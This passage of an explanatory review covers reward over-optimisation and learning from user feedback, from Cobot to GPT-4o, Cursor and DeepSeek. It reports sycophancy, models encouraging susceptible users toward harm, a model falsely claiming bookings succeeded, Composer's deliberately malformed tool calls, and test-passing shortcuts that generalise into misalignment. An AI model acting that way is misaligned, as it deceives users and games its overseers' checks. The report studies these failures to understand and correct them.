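| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
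| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

In this example, the expected result is best when picking from about 150 answers, and each further answer makes it worse. The researchers chose the formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula has log d instead of d inside the brackets, but the gold score again rises and then falls.

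For the gold score to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the answers become less like those in the original comparisons. If the errors were only random, optimisation would favour some answers that the noise had overrated, and the gold score would rise less than the reward model predicted, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The Pong agent went wrong in a similar way.

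Larger reward models and more comparisons both reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original language model, a common precaution, had the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues also worked out what fresh judgements should be worth. If developers split the optimisation into k equal rounds and fit a new reward model before each, the final gold score under reinforcement learning should rise by

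β × d × log k.

With β at 0.25 and d at 4, two rounds add 0.69 and four rounds add 1.39. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from eight to 16, so the first few updates matter most. The researchers derived this result but didn't test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the result can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

The experiment leaves out some of the errors that occur with real people. The gold model's choices were correct by definition, whereas a person may pick an answer that only looks right. The gold and smaller models may also share weaknesses because they are the same kind of program. A verifiable reward avoids the errors that come from fitting a reward model, but an agent can over-optimise it too if the check doesn't cover the whole task.

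Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. They add that using several reward models together, or scoring uncertain answers pessimistically, can reduce the damage. They studied how far developers can safely optimise with a given number of comparisons, a question for which Gao and colleagues had given no clear rule.

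In their theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. The best that any method can do is therefore to find the best of those 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer suits every prompt, the average gain over the original language model is at most

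σ × √(2 × log(1 + 2M)).

The limit is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 5.4 for a million, so a thousand times as much feedback raises it by less than 40%. A second limit, σ√(2K), applies to a language model that may move only a KL divergence of K from the original. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should scale with log M, so a developer who goes from 1,000 comparisons to a million can roughly double it. A smaller K wastes feedback, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

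They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, three smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The predicted relationship between comparisons and gold score accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than a straight line or a square root. As in the 2022 experiment, no people took part. The theory also assumes that someone chose the pairs without knowing anything about the quality of the answers. A teacher who picks each pair based on what the agent has just learned might therefore get more from each comparison than this limit allows.

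## Evidence from systems in use

Volunteers in an experiment reward an agent because a researcher has asked them to. People who use a working system have other things to do and give feedback when they feel like it. One of the first agents to learn from such users was a character in an online chat world.

### An agent with 254 teachers

LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world founded in 1990, is laid out as a mansion in which each room is a chat channel. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton et al., 2000) describes Cobot, a program that ran in the Living Room among its regular users. From May 2000, Cobot could act without being prompted. Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, quoting the sports pages, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a word game in which people sign up to a phrase that someone has just used. Anyone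 present could type a command to reward or punish it. Cobot also counted gestures that users already made to one another, such as a hug or a spank, as weaker rewards and punishments.

Because users' tastes differed, the researchers had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user. When several users were in the room, it acted on a mixture of their policies. The researchers expected a few people to do most of the training, and separate policies stopped those people from deciding how Cobot behaved towards everyone else.

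In five months Cobot took 63,123 actions and received feedback on 3,171 of them, or about 5%. Of the 254 users who gave any feedback, 218 did so 20 times or fewer, while User M did so 594 times. M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for her chose them 99% of the time. The policy for User S, who gave feedback 69 times, chose remarks about the social scene 38% of the time, compared with 11% for a random choice. For most users the learned policy stayed close to random, because they gave too little feedback or showed no consistent preference.

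The average reward per action fell over the five months. In most reinforcement learning this would mean the agent was getting worse, but Isbell and colleagues offer two other explanations. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty and grew tired of things they had enjoyed at first. Satisfied users also stopped bothering to give feedback. M and S both gave less of it over time, even though Cobot had learned what they liked. Rewards fall in both cases, so they don't show whether a user is bored and wants something new or is satisfied and wants more of the same.

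The researchers therefore judged Cobot by whether its policies matched the rewards that people had given. This test shows that the algorithm learned from the feedback, but not that anyone enjoyed the Living Room more as a result. The feedback was also an incomplete record of people's opinions. Users could silence Cobot for a while when it annoyed them (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*). Some also rewarded it for answering a question, which was not one of the nine actions, and the algorithm credited that reward to whichever of the nine Cobot had taken last.

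### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in ChatGPT

Twenty-five years later, OpenAI used feedback from a far larger community. About 500 million people a week were using its chatbot, ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to the chatbot's underlying model, GPT-4o. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

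OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on 2 May, describes several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and then combined. They included better use of feedback from users, changes to the model's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers.

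OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It said user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

A useful signal can do harm when it is combined with another. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 1.0 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a fifth of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.84 to 0.66. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60. The flattering answer starts to win when the ratings make up about 36% of the total, even if both signals remain as accurate as before. OpenAI hasn't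 published the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how close the old model was to such a point.

Before the release, the new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the product, and the ratings were now also part of the reward. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on that kind of test whether or not its answers are good for users.

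The best warning came from a few expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because users had reacted positively, and later said this was the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its pre-release tests and said it would hold back a model for behaviour problems even if the A/B results looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. It kept using user feedback but promised, in its first account, to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which should reduce the reward for momentary flattery. However, Carroll and colleagues' reasoning about preferences that an agent can change suggests that a longer horizon may also give a model more incentive to influence what satisfies its users.

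### What simulated users add

OpenAI changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A few months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had studied the same kind of signal alone, with simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model already trained to avoid harmful answers. A second language model played the user in conversations with it and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the first model on the best- and worst-rated conversations and repeated the process.

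The experiments used four settings, which resembled therapy, booking a trip, advice on a risky decision and questions about politics. When every simulated user gave ratings that a model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In the travel setting, a software error prevented the booking, and users reacted badly when told. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, which the users couldn't check.

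Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from their descriptions and encouraged only them. This is unsurprising, because that strategy earns the most reward. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible and that each user gives a thumbs-up only to the kind of answer she prefers. Giving everyone good advice earns 980 thumbs-ups, giving everyone encouragement earns 20, and giving each group the answer it prefers earns 1,000. Cobot's designers had built it to treat each user differently, whereas this model learned to do so from the users' rewards.

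Such targeting is hard to detect with ordinary tests. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, the model trained with 2% of users susceptible scored the same as before training. Adding conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using a separate language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of travelling, for example by mentioning bad weather.

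All of this happened in conversations of only one or two exchanges, so a short horizon did not prevent it. When the researchers tried up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and the harm did not increase much, but they expect better training methods to change that.

The simulation can show what optimisation does to a model when some users give a certain pattern of ratings, but not how many real users rate that way, because the researchers wrote the pattern into the simulated users' instructions. They think it plausible that a small minority of real users do, and they call their setting for advice on risky decisions unrealistic. Real people may also give fewer clues about how easily they are persuaded, and they rate much less often. Cobot's users responded to about one action in 20. Testing the result on real users would have exposed vulnerable people to harmful advice, so Williams and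 colleagues point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human judgements became better at convincing real evaluators of wrong answers.

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. A conversation with a user can give the model information about her, which it can use to adapt its answers.

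### Training on what programmers do with suggestions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has described two systems that learn from its customers' reactions. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

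0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore gains from a suggestion only when p is above 25%. A designer who wanted a threshold of 40% would use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

This signal mixes the two sources that the report compares. The programmer decides whether to press the key, but an engineer set the reward for each press. The programmer accepts an edit because she wants the code, not to teach the model, so she has little reason to be generous or to reward the model for trying. She also doesn't need to judge long-term effects, although an edit she accepts may cause trouble later.

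Designers must also decide how to interpret a lack of response. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, by the developers of the RLinf training software, describes a similar system for an open-source editor. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so reading a suggestion for 11 seconds counts as rejecting it. TAMER would have left the model unchanged in the same situation.

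Cursor rolls out a new version of Tab and collects the data for the next step in one and a half to two hours. It reports that the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if both figures refer to the same amount of typing, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer. For example, if they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The reward was designed to reduce unwanted suggestions in this way, which benefits users who are trying to concentrate.

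Cursor's other system is Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. They prefer this to simulation because users are much harder to simulate than computers. In A/B tests, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%.

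Composer's engineers also describe two ways in which it gained reward without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the requests Composer issues to read a file or run a command. The engineers at first discarded any example with a malformed call, and Composer learned to issue malformed calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of success is 30%, attempting the task earns −0.4 on average, while a discarded example earns 0. The engineers removed this advantage by counting malformed calls as failures.

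In the other case, Composer asked the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Questions are sometimes the right response, but the reward gave Composer no incentive to stop asking them, and the share of replies that contained edits fell sharply until the engineers changed the reward function. The driving programs that Knox and colleagues reviewed had the opposite fault, since most of their reward functions scored a crash higher than staying parked. In both cases the designer had set the wrong value for inaction relative to a failed attempt. Tab shows that a reward of zero for doing nothing can be right if the designer sets the other rewards to suit it.

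Both of Composer's tricks exploited faults in the code that turned users' reactions into rewards, which an engineer had written in advance, and neither involved fooling a user. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to hide, because people trying to get work done notice when it isn't done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. The GPT-4o update shows how important that condition is. Programmers may be better judges of a model's output than people who want personal advice, because they soon find out whether code works. But the evidence comes from Cursor, which sells the product, and its A/B results don't show how much of the improvement came from live reactions, because it reports no version trained for the same time on another reward.

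### Why DeepSeek used an answer key

Developers can reward a model without human feedback when problems have a definite answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its model R1-Zero in January 2025. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for problems in mathematics, programming and logic gave equal weight to correctness and format. A program checked the model's final answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, and a compiler ran its code against tests. To earn the format reward, the model had to mark where its reasoning began and ended.

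DeepSeek chose not to use reward models for these problems. Its researchers had seen that models trained with them at a large scale learned to exploit the reward models' errors, as one would expect from Gao and colleagues' work on over-optimisation. Retraining a reward model to keep up would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. The researchers didn't reward particular ways of reasoning either, because they suspected that human methods might keep the model from finding better ones. Sutton and Barto also advise rewarding the result and leaving the method to the agent.

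The answer key never changes, but the effect of a correct answer on the model does. For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm compared each answer's reward with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

The table leaves out the format reward and gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
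|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | None to score |

A rare success counts for much more than a routine one. People do something similar when they judge an agent against its usual behaviour, and COACH relies on this. Here the algorithm makes the comparison, so the person who wrote the answer key doesn't have to adjust her standards as the model improves.

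During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternatives, though nobody had rewarded it for any of this. R1-Zero started as a language model already trained on a great deal of human writing, so it did not have to learn mathematics from the reward alone.

DeepSeek wanted R1-Zero's reasoning to be readable but left readability out of the reward. The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The check did not penalize this because it doesn't affect whether the final answer is right. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's performance.

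DeepSeek used reward models for writing and general questions, which have no answer key. It fitted the helpfulness model to 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. To reduce the earlier model's biases, DeepSeek had it judge each pair four times with the answers in varying order, kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure the winners weren't longer overall than the losers. Even so, DeepSeek used this reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps could lead to reward hacking.

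### Tests that are wrong about the code

Software tests are harder to get right than an answer key for arithmetic, and two audits by OpenAI indicate roughly how often experts get them wrong. Both audits examined benchmarks, which developers use to compare finished models.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each one, a model must repair the code from a description of the fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. Its later audit, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), covered 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

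In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests called a new function by the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct repair with any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, while the tests came from a change that repaired three.

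These percentages apply only to the problems the auditors chose, which were ones a model often failed. Tests that reject correct work should be most common among those problems. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of all 500, and that is a minimum because the auditors didn't look at the rest. The sample also leaves out problems whose tests are so lax that incomplete work passes, because models solve those consistently.

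OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too, in July 2026. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. This time the reviewers also found lax tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

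It attributes many of the faults to the tests' origin. A programmer on an open-source project writes tests to confirm one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and has no reason to allow for every other correct solution. The tests were good enough for that purpose but became unreliable when someone used them to define success in general, much as a reward function can fail when its designer moves the agent to a new environment.

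A faulty test in a benchmark produces a wrong score, but in training it affects what a model learns, and the effect depends on whether the test rejects correct answers or accepts wrong ones. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts to repair a piece of code, four of them correct, and the test requires a function name that only one of the four happens to use. By the formula for R1-Zero, that attempt has an advantage of +3.87, and the other three correct repairs have −0.26, the same as the failures. The model learns a little about repairing the code and a little about guessing names. If no attempt uses the right name, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem, which wastes computing but does no other harm.

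A lax test is more dangerous because training favours whatever passes it. If an incomplete repair is easier to produce than a complete one, the model will find it more often, and each success makes the model more likely to repeat it. The score still rises, so nobody has an obvious reason to look for the problem. In *TritonRL*, for example, models passed their unit tests during training by calling ready-made modules.

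The audits can't show how common such faults are in the tests that companies train on, which may be better or worse than those in public benchmarks. A developer can also discard problems that no attempt solves, although that removes only some of the tests that are too strict and none that are too lax. But the engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Verified in 2024 were looking for these faults and still missed many, so careful expert review is evidently not enough.

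The audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning included a detail that the tests required, which came from later release notes. When a test requires information missing from the task description, a model can pass by remembering it, and a reward based on that test would reinforce memory instead of skill.

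### When cheating on tests affects other behaviour

In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic and Redwood Research, a safety research group, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a paper about the kind of programming tasks that Anthropic uses to train its own models. They found that a model that learned to cheat on such tasks also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, though nobody had trained it to do so.

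One explanation is that training teaches a model both an action and what kind of action it is. If the model associates a shortcut with dishonesty, rewarding the shortcut may also strengthen other dishonest behaviour. This suggests a remedy called inoculation, in which developers tell the model during training that the shortcut is allowed. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the idea makes sense, though he admits it sounds insane, because a model can learn how to do something without becoming inclined to do it if training keeps the two distinct. He doubts that inoculation would fully work on a sufficiently advanced system. Inoculation also leaves the faulty test in place, so the model still learns the shortcut.

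### Pleasing a rater and passing a check

A flattering answer and a program that passes its tests without working both earn reward they don't deserve, but different people can notice the problem. The person who rates a flattering answer is the person being flattered, so her ratings don't reveal it. With GPT-4o, the warning came from testers who weren't being told what they wanted to hear. A programmer who reads a fake solution can often see at once that it is fake, but automatic tests exist so that nobody has to read thousands of solutions.

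Engineers also repair the two kinds of reward differently. They can close a gap in a test and rerun the test on every earlier solution. OpenAI couldn't correct its users this way, and could only change how much their ratings counted and bring in other judges. Unlike a gap in a test, which is the same for every solution, human weaknesses vary from person to person, so a model can get higher ratings by working out whom it is talking to.

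One kind of signal would often have caught an error that the other missed. A program with access to the booking system would have detected the false claims in the experiment by Williams and colleagues. Almost any human reader would have objected to reasoning that changed language halfway through. Composer's malformed tool calls are harder to classify, because users supplied the reactions and engineers wrote the rule that discarded some of those reactions.

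None of these cases cleanly shows that the source of the reward caused the error. OpenAI changed several parts of GPT-4o's training at once. DeepSeek used answer keys for mathematics and reward models for general questions, so any difference in results could come from the subject. The audits of SWE-bench involved no training. Williams and colleagues did isolate the feedback, but with simulated users. The published cases are also a biased sample, because companies tend to describe successes they want to advertise and failures their customers have already noticed. To find out how thumbs-up and thumbs-down data affected GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without that data and compare the two models on a measure other than thumbs ratings. OpenAI does not report such a comparison in either of its accounts.
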